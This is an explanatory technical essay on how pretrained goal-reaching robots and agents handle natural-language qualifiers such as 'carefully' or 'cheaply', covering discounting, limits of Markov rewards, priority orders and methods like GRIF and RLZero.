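# Telling pretrained agents about trade-offs in natural language

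## What is a pretrained goal-reaching agent, and how is it told what to do?

A pretrained goal-reaching agent is a robot or computer program that learns to bring about many different outcomes before a user gives it a particular one to pursue. The user may specify that outcome with a picture of a tidy table, a score to maximise, or a sentence such as "clear the table". People who use sentences usually also say how they want the task done. They ask an assistant to clear the table but go gently with the glasses, or to book a trip to Lisbon and keep it cheap. They are asking the agent to give up some of one good, such as time or comfort, for more of another, and how well it can do so depends on what it learned beforehand.

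### Learning before there is a task

An agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and observes again. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the consequences of their actions. A designer judges policies by a reward, a number attached to each step. The agent tries to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A delivery robot might earn 1 for each parcel and lose 5 for each collision, and these numbers fix the trade-off between deliveries and collisions in advance.

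An agent trained to maximize a particular reward needs new training for each new task. In reward-free pretraining, the agent instead trains on experience or demonstrations before anyone has specified the reward for its later task. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) describe this setting as a Markov decision process (the standard model of states, actions and the chances of moving from one state to another) without the reward. The agent can still learn which actions lead to which states.

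*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems for this kind of training, states the aim in its strictest form. The agent should learn, from recorded trajectories without rewards, to reach any state from any other in the fewest steps. The result is a goal-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes a goal as an extra input and acts to reach it. Training still uses a reward, but no person has to specify it because the algorithm computes it from whichever goal it has drawn. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses −1 on every step and 0 on arrival. Ignoring discounting, an agent that arrives after 20 steps scores about −20 and one that arrives after 35 scores about −35. The only preference this training contains about how the agent reaches a goal is for speed, so a jerky route of 20 steps beats a smooth one of 35 to the same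 place.

Other researchers want agents that can pursue almost any reward, including rewards for reaching a goal. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains on reward-free experience and can then produce approximately optimal policies for a large class of rewards, without further learning or planning. The successor measure makes this possible. It records how often the agent will visit each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. If a policy yields three discounted visits to the kitchen and one to the hall, and the kitchen is worth 2 and the hall −1, the policy is worth 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. If the reward changes, only this calculation has to be redone.

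"Reward-free" pretraining can still give an agent a way of moving that no user chose. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a policy in simulation without any task reward and ran it on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. But they included penalties during training to keep the robot within safe physical limits, and a signal that favoured motion resembling recorded human movement.

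### Target states, reward functions and sentences

A target state describes how the world should be at the end, such as the cup on the table or the robot's limbs in a certain pose. It may specify every variable, as in OGBench, or only some of them. When Li and colleagues gave their humanoid a series of target poses, they discarded the velocities, and the robot still moved smoothly from one pose to the next. The targets didn't specify smoothness, so it must have come from the training. There are formal limits on how well target states can specify the way an agent should act, although a richer description of the state loosens some of them.

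A reward function assigns a number to every state along the way, so it can score how the agent reaches a state as well as where it ends up. The models of Tirinzoni and Li turn a reward into a behaviour with a short calculation. During pretraining, the model learns a numerical description B(s) of each state s. Given a reward r, it takes a sample of states, multiplies each B(s) by r(s), and averages the results into a vector z, which the policy takes as input. For a target state g, the vector is B(g), so the policy receives goals and rewards in the same form. Because averaging is linear, the vector for a mixed reward a·r₁ + b·r₂ is a·z₁ + b·z₂ (up to rescaling). A user who can write down two rewards can therefore mix them in chosen proportions. Li and colleagues combined a reward for walking backwards with one for raising the arms, and the robot did both at once. *I-BFM* (2026) extends the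 approach to objects, with rewards that produce carrying, pushing and kicking.

Even an exact reward may be only partly passed on to the agent. Sikchi and colleagues point out that such a model approximates the user's reward with the features it learned in pretraining, so it loses whatever those features cannot represent, which in the extreme case is the whole reward. They also searched for a better z for each of four pretrained models by trial in the environment, and performance rose by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. The models were therefore already capable of better behaviour than they showed with the z their own procedure had computed from the reward.

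Anyone can ask an agent to carry a cup carefully, but few people can write a reward function for it. An instruction-conditioned agent takes its goal as a sentence. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) lists text alongside goals, motion capture and video as ways to prompt a behavioural foundation model. Either another program translates the sentence into a target or a reward, or the policy takes the words directly as input.

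### Robot policies and language-model agents

Most of the evidence on how agents treat sentences about trade-offs concerns two kinds of instruction-conditioned agent. Neither kind starts with goal-reaching pretraining in OGBench's strict sense.

These robots run vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual recipe in *π0.7*, a report from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Engineers start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text, and adapt it with recorded robot trajectories. At each moment in a recording, the network receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and has to predict the next short run of motor commands. Training by imitation, or behaviour cloning, makes the demonstrated commands as probable as possible given those inputs. The objective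 doesn't include the number of steps or whether the robot reached the goal. As Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) observe in *TempoBridge*, the instruction specifies what to achieve, while how to move, including how fast and how cautiously, is implicit in the demonstrations.

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, running code or browsing over many steps. To book a trip, it might search for flights, compare the results and fill in a form. The files and web pages it works on are its environment, as the room is the robot's. It is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on high-quality examples of the work they want. If they also add reinforcement learning on selected tasks, that stage uses a reward, so only the earlier training counts as reward-free.

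Park and colleagues present goal-reaching as reinforcement learning's natural counterpart to next-token prediction. Both kinds of training draw general abilities from unlabelled data, but they teach different things. A goal-reaching agent can in principle combine parts of separate trajectories into one that was never recorded, for instance by moving two objects in succession after seeing only single moves. According to Tirinzoni and colleagues, models that imitate demonstrations do well when the data are good but tend to be limited to the behaviour in the data. A qualifier such as "slowly" also requires a different change from each agent, because a strict goal-reacher hurries by default, while an imitator moves as its demonstrators did.

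### Words that ask for a trade-off

A qualifier is a word or phrase that specifies how to do a task or what to be careful with, such as "slowly" in "carry the cup to the table *slowly*". If the cup is full, the qualifier indicates a trade-off, a choice in which getting more of one good means giving up some of another. Here, arriving sooner means a greater risk of spilling.

Suppose one flight costs £300 and takes three hours, and another costs £120 and takes nine. The first saves six hours for an extra £180, or £30 an hour. A weight is the rate at which someone gives up one good for another, and the two flights tie at a weight of £30 an hour. A traveller who says that an hour is worth £20 has stated a weight that favours the cheap flight. If an agent books the fast one anyway, its implied weight, which an observer can infer from the choice, is at least £30 an hour. A third flight that costs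 £320 and takes five hours is worse than the £300 flight at every weight, because it is both slower and more expensive. The other two are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another.

Some preferences have no rate of exchange. "As few changes as possible, then the lowest price" is a priority order, in which a lower objective counts only when the higher ones are tied. Price decides between two direct flights, but no saving justifies an extra change. "Nothing over £200" is a hard constraint, a limit the agent must not cross whatever it would gain. It rules out the £300 flight regardless of the hours saved, and it expresses no preference between a fare of £199 and one of £50. The word "cheaply" alone could mean a preference with a rate of exchange, a priority order or a hard constraint.

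Compliance is whether behaviour changed in the way the qualifier specified, and it must be measured separately from task success. A robot told to bring a full cup to the table "slowly" might deliver it at its usual pace, succeeding without complying, or move slowly but drop it, complying without succeeding. Lee and colleagues therefore keep two scores for their robot. One counts the runs that complete the task at any pace, and the other records whether a successful run also shows the requested relative tempo. The tempo is relative because "slowly" doesn't specify a speed, so an observer can judge it only against what the robot would have done without the word.

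### What a sentence expresses and what an agent does with it

Whether language can convey a trade-off to a pretrained agent depends on whether a sentence can express the intended trade-off precisely enough for an agent to follow it, and on whether the agent acts on what the sentence expresses. If the agent spills a cup, we can't tell from the spill which of these went wrong, but the remedies differ. Better wording can fix a vague request, but it won't help if the agent's actions don't depend on the wording.

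A robot experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) shows how far an agent's behaviour can depart from a clear instruction. The experimenters told π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, *not* to do a task. It completed the task in 29 of 30 runs (96.7 per cent), against 86.7 per cent in the baseline runs. The sample is small, but that many completions make it unlikely that the robot was mostly obeying. The words had still registered inside the network. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, identified the category of prompt with over 99 per cent accuracy in each of the language-capable models in the study.

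Part of the explanation is that most language-conditioned robot policies use language mainly as a "task identifier", as Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) put it in *How to Instruct Your Robot*. A label such as "open the drawer" identifies the task in a demonstration but doesn't describe the contacts, spatial relations or subgoals. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) and *LA4VLA* (2026) describe common practice in much the same way. Physical Intelligence's models before π0.7 received only a short description of the task. π0.7 adds other information, including labels for the speed and quality of each recorded episode.

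Often the policy does not even need the identifier. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, typically assigns one task to each arrangement of objects, as *LangGap* (2026) notes, so the policy can tell the task from the image. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained on images alone succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, compared with 47.8 per cent for the version with instructions.

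Language does appear to influence what VLAs do. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions to π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and traced the effects through the layers that generate actions. Synonyms and the names of objects absent from the scene made little difference, but an empty instruction had a strong effect, as did swapping "left" for "right". Their method detects whether words influence the action, not whether the model interprets them correctly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that, with a missing or wrong prompt, models succeeded at least twice as often on tasks that the scene made obvious as on visually ambiguous ones. Language seems to matter when the image leaves the choice of task open. An image of a full cup also doesn't show how fast the speaker wants it carried, so a policy has to get that from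 the words. But labels that only name tasks give it little chance to learn to connect "slowly" with any particular motion, even if the underlying vision-language model already represents what the word means.

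## What can a sentence ask for that a target state cannot?

A strict goal-reaching agent hurries by default, but it gives up some speed for a better chance of arriving. The discount factor γ determines how much speed it gives up for a given increase in that chance. Engineers choose γ before training, so the user who later supplies a target state cannot change it.

### The trade-off built into goal-reaching

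*PlanGAN* (2020) uses the standard objective, in which the agent earns a reward only when its state satisfies the goal and maximises the discounted sum of rewards. If that reward is 1, the discount is γ per step, and no rewards count after the agent first reaches the goal, then a run that arrives after T steps scores γᵀ and a run that never arrives scores 0. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) cancels the later rewards by setting the discount to 0 at the goal. A route that takes T steps and succeeds with probability p is therefore worth p × γᵀ.

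Suppose a delivery robot can reach an office by two routes. Route A takes 5 steps and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while route B takes 10 steps and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.99, A is worth 0.80 × 0.99⁵ = 0.761 and B is worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.859, so the robot takes B. At γ = 0.95, the values are 0.619 for A and 0.569 for B, so the robot takes A. The routes tie when γ⁵ = 0.80/0.95, or γ ≈ 0.966.

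The discount factor γ can be read as the chance that the agent gets another step. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) similarly interprets discounting as looking at the agent's state after a random number of steps. At γ = 0.99 the agent can expect about 100 steps, so a detour of five extra steps adds little risk of running out before it reaches the goal. At γ = 0.95 it can expect only about 20, and the same detour adds a serious risk.

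Other versions of the objective lead to the same choice. If the agent loses 1 on every step until it arrives, the total discounted loss is (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) for a run of T steps and 1/(1 − γ) for a run that never arrives, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.95. The difference is γᵀ/(1 − γ), the old score multiplied by a constant, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the objective is to go to the goal and stay there, and *ViSA* (2026) uses a similar one. An agent that arrives after T steps and can stay there also scores γᵀ.

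Both routes end in the same target state, "parcel in the office". A user sending a leaflet may prefer route A and a user sending a passport may prefer route B, but neither can express that preference by describing the parcel's final position more exactly.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) addresses the same problem in planning, for tasks in which an agent can end up in a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. In one example, a traveller has an expensive concert ticket but remembers the concert only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while an ordinary flight with a connection is much cheaper but might not. The traveller should take the ordinary flight, because missing the concert costs no more than the ticket. The other example is an ascent of Everest, where failure can mean death, so the planner should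 first maximise the chance of success and compare costs only among the plans that achieve that maximum.

"Be at the concert" and "be on the summit" are both target states, but they leave out that the traveller assigns a finite penalty to failure, while the climbers have a priority order. The penalty also determines when to give up. In the version that Kolobov and colleagues adopt, the agent gives up once the expected cost of reaching the goal is at least as high as the penalty for missing it. People easily express all of this in words, for instance by telling an assistant to get them to the concert unless getting there costs more than the ticket did.

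### Three routes with a tray of glasses

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray of glasses to the kitchen by one of three routes. It always gets there, but it may break glasses on the way. An expected breakage of 0.30 means an average of three broken glasses in ten runs. A user who would trade time against broken glasses at a fixed rate can state a weight, such as "a broken glass is as bad as five minutes' delay". The last two columns convert the expected breakages to minutes at two such weights and add them to each route's time.

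| Route | Minutes | Expected breakages | Cost at 5 minutes per breakage | Cost at 15 minutes per breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Slow | 5 | 0.02 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

If each breakage counts as w minutes, the fast route totals 2 + 0.30w minutes and the slow route 5 + 0.02w. The totals are equal at w = 3/0.28, or about 10.7. The robot should take the fast route if w is lower than that and the slow route if it is higher. If the user gives only the target state "tray in the kitchen", the robot takes the fast route whatever the glasses are worth.

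No weight selects the middle route. It beats the fast route only if the weight is above 20, because it takes two extra minutes to avoid 0.10 breakages, and it beats the slow route only if the weight is below about 5.6. Yet the middle route is Pareto-optimal among the three, since the fast route causes more breakages and the slow one takes longer.

A user can still ask for the middle route by saying "break as little as you can, within four minutes". The four-minute limit is a hard constraint that rules out the slow route, and the middle route breaks less than the other remaining route.

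The constraint has to apply to every run. If the user only wants the *average* time to stay within four minutes, the robot can take the slow route on two runs in three and the fast route on the third. It then averages exactly four minutes and 0.113 breakages, compared with 0.20 for the middle route. But two runs in three take five minutes, which is too long for a host whose guests are waiting each time. "Within four minutes" could refer to the average, although most people would probably understand it as a limit on each run.

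A priority order can also give different results from a weight. "As few breakages as possible, and then as quickly as possible" selects the slow route, as does any weight above 10.7, so the two kinds of request give the same result here. If the menu also included a route that takes an hour and breaks 0.01 glasses on average, the priority order would select it to prevent a further 0.01 breakages on average. A weight would have to exceed 5,500 minutes per breakage to do the same.

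For any fixed list of routes, a large enough weight leads to the same choice as the priority order, but a longer list may need a larger weight. Kolobov and colleagues prove a similar result for goal-reaching. If the penalty for failure is high enough, minimising the expected cost yields a policy that is also optimal under the Everest rule. The penalty needed depends on the problem, which the user may know little about, while the wording of the priority order stays the same across problems.

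### Could a richer target state do the same work?

One could object that these target states leave out too much. An engineer could include a clock, a bank balance and a count of broken glasses in the state. The user could then ask for a state in which the tray is in the kitchen, nothing is broken and the clock shows no more than four minutes. This is still a legitimate target, because a goal may be a set of states rather than a single one, as it is in *ViSA*.

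The objection is partly right. Assume that at most one glass breaks per run, so that a route's expected number of breakages equals its chance of a breakage, and that each step takes a minute. With the target "in the kitchen, nothing broken", the fast, middle and slow routes are worth 0.70γ², 0.80γ⁴ and 0.98γ⁵. The agent now takes breakages into account, but γ still determines how it trades them against time. It picks the fast route when γ is below about 0.894 and the slow route when γ is higher, and it never picks the middle one.

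If the target also includes the four-minute limit, the slow route scores 0, and the middle route beats the fast one when γ is above about 0.935. A richer target state can therefore impose a hard constraint and, with a suitable γ, select the middle route, which no linear weight could do.

But the target only divides outcomes into hits and misses. Suppose a closed door adds three minutes to every route, so that none meets the four-minute limit. Every delivery then scores 0, the same as dropping the tray at the start, and the agent has no reason to prefer a careful delivery after five minutes to no delivery at all. The user surely prefers the late delivery, and can say so by adding "and if you can't make it in four, just be as quick as you can" to the instruction.

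Target states also handle outcomes better than the target poorly. Consider a travel agent whose target is "trip booked, £200 left in the account". If the balance has to match exactly, a booking that leaves £260 fails. If the target is "at least £200 left", then £260 and £200 are equally good, and the agent has no reason to look for a cheaper ticket. The user could set the target at the best possible balance, but would first have to know what that is. The user can say "Spend as little as you can" without knowing it.

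Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish between an agent that walks straight into the fire and one that stands still for ever, although anyone who set the task would. Abel and colleagues suggest a richer notion of a task, which can include how the agent reaches the goal and what it should settle for. For example, the agent could be asked to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a subgoal in under twenty.

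### What a reward function leaves out

A target only separates hits from misses, so a user might replace it with a reward that subtracts 1 for each broken glass and 0.5 for any run over four minutes. The expected penalty is then 0.30 for the fast route, 0.20 for the middle route and 0.52 for the slow route, so the middle route wins. The reward can favor the middle route because the penalty for time is no longer proportional to the minutes.

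But this charge is not a hard constraint. With a charge of 0.5 for lateness, a route that breaks 0.02 glasses and is late once in a hundred runs has a total penalty of 0.025, which beats the middle route. The robot rejects it only if the charge exceeds 18, or 180 if the route is late once in a thousand runs. Whatever finite charge the user picks, the robot will still accept a small enough chance of being late.

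Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make this kind of limit precise for rewards that are scalar (a single number) and Markovian (dependent on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier). They concede that such a reward can make almost any one policy, or way of behaving, optimal if the policy involves no randomness and depends only on the current state. Their stricter test requires the reward to rank *all* policies as the user would, because training on hard problems rarely finds the best policy and the reward must still favour the better of two imperfect ones.

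By this test, a scalar Markovian reward can combine several objectives only as a linear weighting. Skalse and Abate prove that it cannot express a priority order, or the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, except in degenerate cases such as objectives that never conflict. They define the threshold on averages, so the result applies even if "within four minutes" only means within four minutes on average.

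They also consider attitudes to risk. Suppose one policy always scores 5, and another scores 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious user may well prefer the certain 5. Economists often model this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total score. The certain option is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble only ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66.

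Skalse and Abate show that a designer cannot, in general, build the curve into the reward itself when γ is at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical cases. If two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, the totals they assign can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Roughly, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already collected, and a Markovian reward cannot depend on that. Here too a richer state helps. If the state contains a running total, the designer can give its square root as the reward when the episode ends.

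Some instructions are about what the agent *could* do. "You should always be able to return to the start" rules out actions that would make going back impossible, such as letting a door lock behind the agent, but it doesn't require the agent to go back. A designer can list the places with no way back in any one building and penalise them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward captures this kind of requirement in every environment, because the places with no way back differ between buildings. The same sentence can be used unchanged when the agent moves to another building.

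Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, even when the tasks involve no risk or conflict between goods. Abel and colleagues consider a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and prove that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Any of the four directions will do, but no reward for individual moves makes these four policies better than all the others.

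Another of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Picture a cleaning robot that alternates between a kitchen and a hall and has a red and a blue cloth. Its owner says "use a different cloth in each room". Let k₁ and k₂ be what the robot earns for using red and blue in the kitchen, and h₁ and h₂ what it earns for using them in the hall. The acceptable policies earn k₁ + h₂ and k₂ + h₁, and the unacceptable ones k₁ + h₁ and k₂ + h₂. Both pairs add up to k₁ + k₂ + h₁ + h₂, so the two acceptable policies can't both beat the two unacceptable ones. (Discounting changes the size of these numbers but not the argument.)

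The owner's instruction is clear and simple. The reward fails because the right cloth for the hall depends on what the robot does in the kitchen, but the reward for each room cannot depend on what happens in the other.

Such cases also arose when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In almost every condition they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the smaller the share of sets that a reward could express. These are toy problems, and real users don't pick acceptable behaviours at random, so the shares are weak evidence about ordinary requests.

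They also give an efficient algorithm that decides, for a finite and fully known environment, whether a suitable reward exists, and constructs it if it does. They tried it on the grid with the fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The task was to be very cautious near the fire, choosing only moves that could not lead into it. An agent that learned from the constructed reward quickly found a cautious policy, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. A reward can therefore express at least some kinds of caution, if someone works out the right one for that environment.

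That last condition matters for an agent that works in many environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them.

### Seventeen ways to write down an objective

To get round the limits of Markov rewards, researchers have proposed many other formats for specifying objectives. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare seventeen formats in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether, in every environment, one format can express every ranking of policies that the other can.

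Some formats fix a particular weakness of Markov rewards. A reward machine is a reward function with a small memory of what has happened so far. It can handle the two-cloth task because it can reward the robot for changing cloths between rooms. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, expresses conditions such as "never enter the wet area, and eventually reach the kitchen".

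But a formula in that logic is either true or false of a run, so it can only sort runs into two groups. A user who says "the cheaper the better" about flights that cost £120, £200 and £300 is ranking all three, and no single formula can express that ranking. A Markov reward can easily rank all three.

Another format gives each complete run a score of any kind and averages the scores. It can express the reward machine's task and every temporal-logic formula, but not a threshold on probability. Suppose a courier's contract requires at least half of all parcels to arrive by noon and pays nothing extra for doing better, so the courier is indifferent between 60 and 90 per cent. But if on-time runs score more than late ones, 90 per cent always has the higher average. To express the contract, the designer must apply a rule to the average, such as "1 if it is at least 0.5, otherwise 0".

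Some priority orders can't be expressed in any format that sums up each policy in one number. Suppose that safety matters first and speed second, and that both vary continuously. At every level of safety, the fastest policy needs a higher number than the slowest, so each level takes up an interval of the number line. Because safety comes first, the intervals for different levels can't overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, but there are more levels of safety than there are fractions, so no assignment of numbers can work. Subramani and colleagues use a result of this kind to show that even an arbitrary function from policies to numbers can't express every ordering of policies.

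Subramani and colleagues find no format that is both highly expressive and easy to train with. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express a ranking that the other two can't. The formats at the top of the comparison can express everything that those below them can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these top formats is practical to optimise in general, but they didn't study training. Some of their proofs rely on generous assumptions, such as unlimited numerical precision or a separate reward function for every possible transition.

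The rankings that no score can express may not be worth expressing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions acts as if maximising the average of some score. Subramani and colleagues point out that if there are finitely many possible runs and the user cares only about how likely each one is, a ranking that no score on runs can express must break one of these conditions. A strict priority for the glasses breaks continuity, which implies that a small enough risk of a bad outcome is worth taking for some gain. Few people would wait an hour to reduce expected breakages from 0.02 to 0.01. Someone who says "whatever you do, don't break anything" probably means that breakages should have a very large weight, though how to interpret such words is a separate problem.

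This objection weakens the case for strict priorities more than it weakens the others. The courier's indifference above one half comes from a contract and isn't irrational. The owner with two cloths satisfies all the conditions, since a score on whole runs can express that task, although a Markov reward can't because it has no memory.

A user can write "use a different cloth in each room" or "don't do anything you couldn't undo" without choosing a format. If another program then translates the sentence into a target state or a Markov reward, part of the request may be lost before the agent acts, even if the program interprets the sentence correctly. A policy that takes the words directly as input avoids this loss.

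## How does a sentence become behaviour, and where can a qualifier be lost?

Suppose someone tells a household robot to "carry the cup to the table carefully". Most systems first convert the sentence into something else, such as a picture of the finished scene, a short video or a reward function. The word "carefully" can then affect the robot's behaviour only to the extent that the conversion preserves its meaning.

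### Turning the sentence into a target

A robot can learn to reach goals from unlabelled recordings, because the last image of a recording can serve as its goal. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this to make up for a shortage of labelled data. About 7,000 of its recordings had an instruction and 47,000 did not. In its system, GRIF, one encoder turns an instruction ℓ into a vector f(ℓ), and another turns a recording's first image s₀ and last image g into a vector h(s₀, g). Training moves the two vectors closer together if the instruction and images belong to the same recording, and further apart otherwise. A single policy then chooses each action from the current image and a vector z, which can come from either encoder.

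The unlabelled recordings helped a great deal. On 15 new instructions, GRIF had the highest success rate in all three test scenes, while a policy trained only on the labelled recordings completed none of the tasks.

But h uses only the first and last images. If one operator carries the cup carefully and another swings it across the room, h gives both recordings the same vector when their first and last images match. Training therefore pulls "carry the cup to the table" and "carry the cup to the table carefully" towards the same point.

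Suppose the sentences ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ map to the same goal, so that f(ℓ₁) = f(ℓ₂) = z. In every state s, the policy π(a | s, z) then gives each action the same probability after either sentence. If the robot starts in the same place, its first action has the same distribution after either sentence, so its second state does too, and so on to the end of the run. The two sentences therefore produce the same distribution of behaviour, with the same expected proportion of spills. This same-goal argument holds for any policy, good or bad, that receives the sentence only as a goal.

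In practice, GRIF's encoder may leave some distance between the two vectors. Myers and colleagues also tried training the encoders together with the policy, and f could then learn from labelled recordings to mark the difference, if the labels described it. But most of the recordings have no labels, and from those the policy learns to act on vectors that contain nothing about the motion between the first image and the last.

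The argument also suggests a way to test whether a policy receives more than the goal. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) uses pairs of instructions that share an end state. In one pair, the robot must put a carrot on a plate in a scene with a transparent barrier, approaching the carrot from either the far side or the near side. In another, it must grasp the carrot by the green end or the orange end. A policy that receives only "carrot on plate" approaches from the far side with the same probability q under both instructions. It complies with "far side" with probability q and with "near side" with probability at most 1 − q, so its average compliance is at most 50 per cent. A policy that reliably does better must have received more than the goal.

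*Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction* (2018) acknowledges this weakness in its own design. One part of the model predicts a goal from the instruction, and a second part generates actions from that goal without access to the instruction. The model may reach the right place but is unlikely to meet conditions on how it gets there, and such conditions are common in the instructions it was built for. The paper proposes giving the second part access to the instruction too.

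Another remedy is to supply more goals. The model in *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) generates a series of goal states as it carries out an instruction. A series can specify a route, such as one that keeps the cup away from the edge of the counter, but the policy still sets the pace between goals. To convey the pace too, the goals have to be as close together in time as the frames of a video.

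### Turning the sentence into a video

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) generates such a video from the user's text and has the agent imitate it. Nobody has to label the agent's recordings, and the agent doesn't train again for each new prompt. The method's three steps are called imagine, project and imitate.

In the first step, a video model generates a video of the agent's body doing what the text describes. An existing network, InternVideo2, gives a video and its description similar vectors. The video model learns to reconstruct unlabelled recordings of the agent from their vectors, and when a user types a prompt, the model uses the prompt's vector instead.

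The imagined frames can be blurred or physically impossible, so the second step replaces them with real ones. For each imagined frame, the system searches the agent's past experience for the observation that looks most similar. It compares short runs of frames (usually the current frame and the three before it) because a single image doesn't show velocity. The agent's records also contain the joint positions and velocities for each real observation, so the result is a sequence of detailed physical states.

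The third step picks a policy from a family {π_z} that the agent learned without rewards. The aim is to match the distribution of states the policy visits, ρ^π, to the distribution of states in the video, ρ^E. Sikchi and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They prove that the mismatch is at most −J plus a term for how far the policy strays from the agent's past data. J is the policy's return under the reward log(ρ^E/ρ), where ρ is the distribution of states in the past data. This reward is high in states that are more common in the video than in that data.

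Estimating this reward would require another network for each prompt. Removing the logarithm, so that the reward is ρ^E/ρ, makes that network unnecessary. The model represents each state by a vector of features φ(s), and the policy's z is the average of (ρ^E/ρ) × φ(s) over past data. The ρ cancels, so z is the average of φ(s) over the frames of the video. The versions with and without the logarithm performed almost identically.

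This average can distinguish careful from careless carrying even if both end with the cup in the same place. Suppose one feature is hand speed. A video of careful carrying at 0.2 metres per second gives an average of 0.2, and a careless one at 1 metre per second gives 1, so the vectors differ and the policies can differ too.

Some aspects of manner still get lost. A hand that moves steadily at 0.5 metres per second has the same average speed as one that spends half its time at 0 and half at 1, so a model whose only feature is speed can't distinguish smooth carrying from jerky carrying. Adding the square of the speed as a feature separates the two, because its averages are 0.25 and 0.5. But no set of state features preserves order, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Two videos that contain the same states in different orders produce the same z.

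Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 prompts with four simulated bodies, running each prompt five times. The language model GPT-4o compared a video of each run with one from a baseline policy and chose the one that better matched the prompt. RLZero won 104 of 125 comparisons (83.2 per cent). GenRL, an earlier method that trains a new policy for every prompt, won 96 (76.8 per cent) against the same baseline. The difference is small, but RLZero needed about 25 seconds per prompt, while GenRL needed three to five hours of training.

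Some prompts described a way of moving. RLZero won all five comparisons for "strut like a horse" and three of five for "crawl like a worm", where GenRL won none. But no two prompts asked for the same task in different manners, so the experiment doesn't measure what adding "carefully" would change. The judge also saw only every eighth frame, which makes small differences in timing hard to detect.

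Sikchi and colleagues also tried skipping the video by training a small network to convert the vector of a video or text directly into z. On the two-legged Walker, this version won 65.7 per cent of its comparisons, while the full method won 91.4 per cent. The sequence of states seems to help, although a better network might close some of the gap.

The word "carefully" can be lost before the averaging. The video model was small and sensitive to wording, and it failed on prompts as simple as "kick", so a request for careful carrying might produce a video of ordinary carrying. The image search sometimes matched the background instead of the body, and it matched Walker's head to its legs because they look alike. If the agent's past experience contains no slow movements, the search can only return fast ones.

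### Turning the sentence into a reward

A reward can penalise an agent for rushing or tilting a cup during a task, but a program first has to derive that reward from the sentence. *LiFT* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a vision-language model to measure how closely the latest frames of a Minecraft game matched the instruction, and rewarded the agent accordingly. The agent learned from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 50 per cent of test runs, compared with 19 per cent for the imitation policy it started from.

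The rewards were still coarse. They were generally high when the agent did something related to the instruction, but often not highest at the decisive moment. In a shorter training run, success fell from 42 per cent to zero when the agent started without the imitation policy. Nam and colleagues suspect that training a model to match videos with captions doesn't prepare it to judge fine details of motion. A video of someone carrying a cup matches "carry the cup carefully" fairly well even if the person is hurrying, so the extra reward for care may be smaller than the noise.

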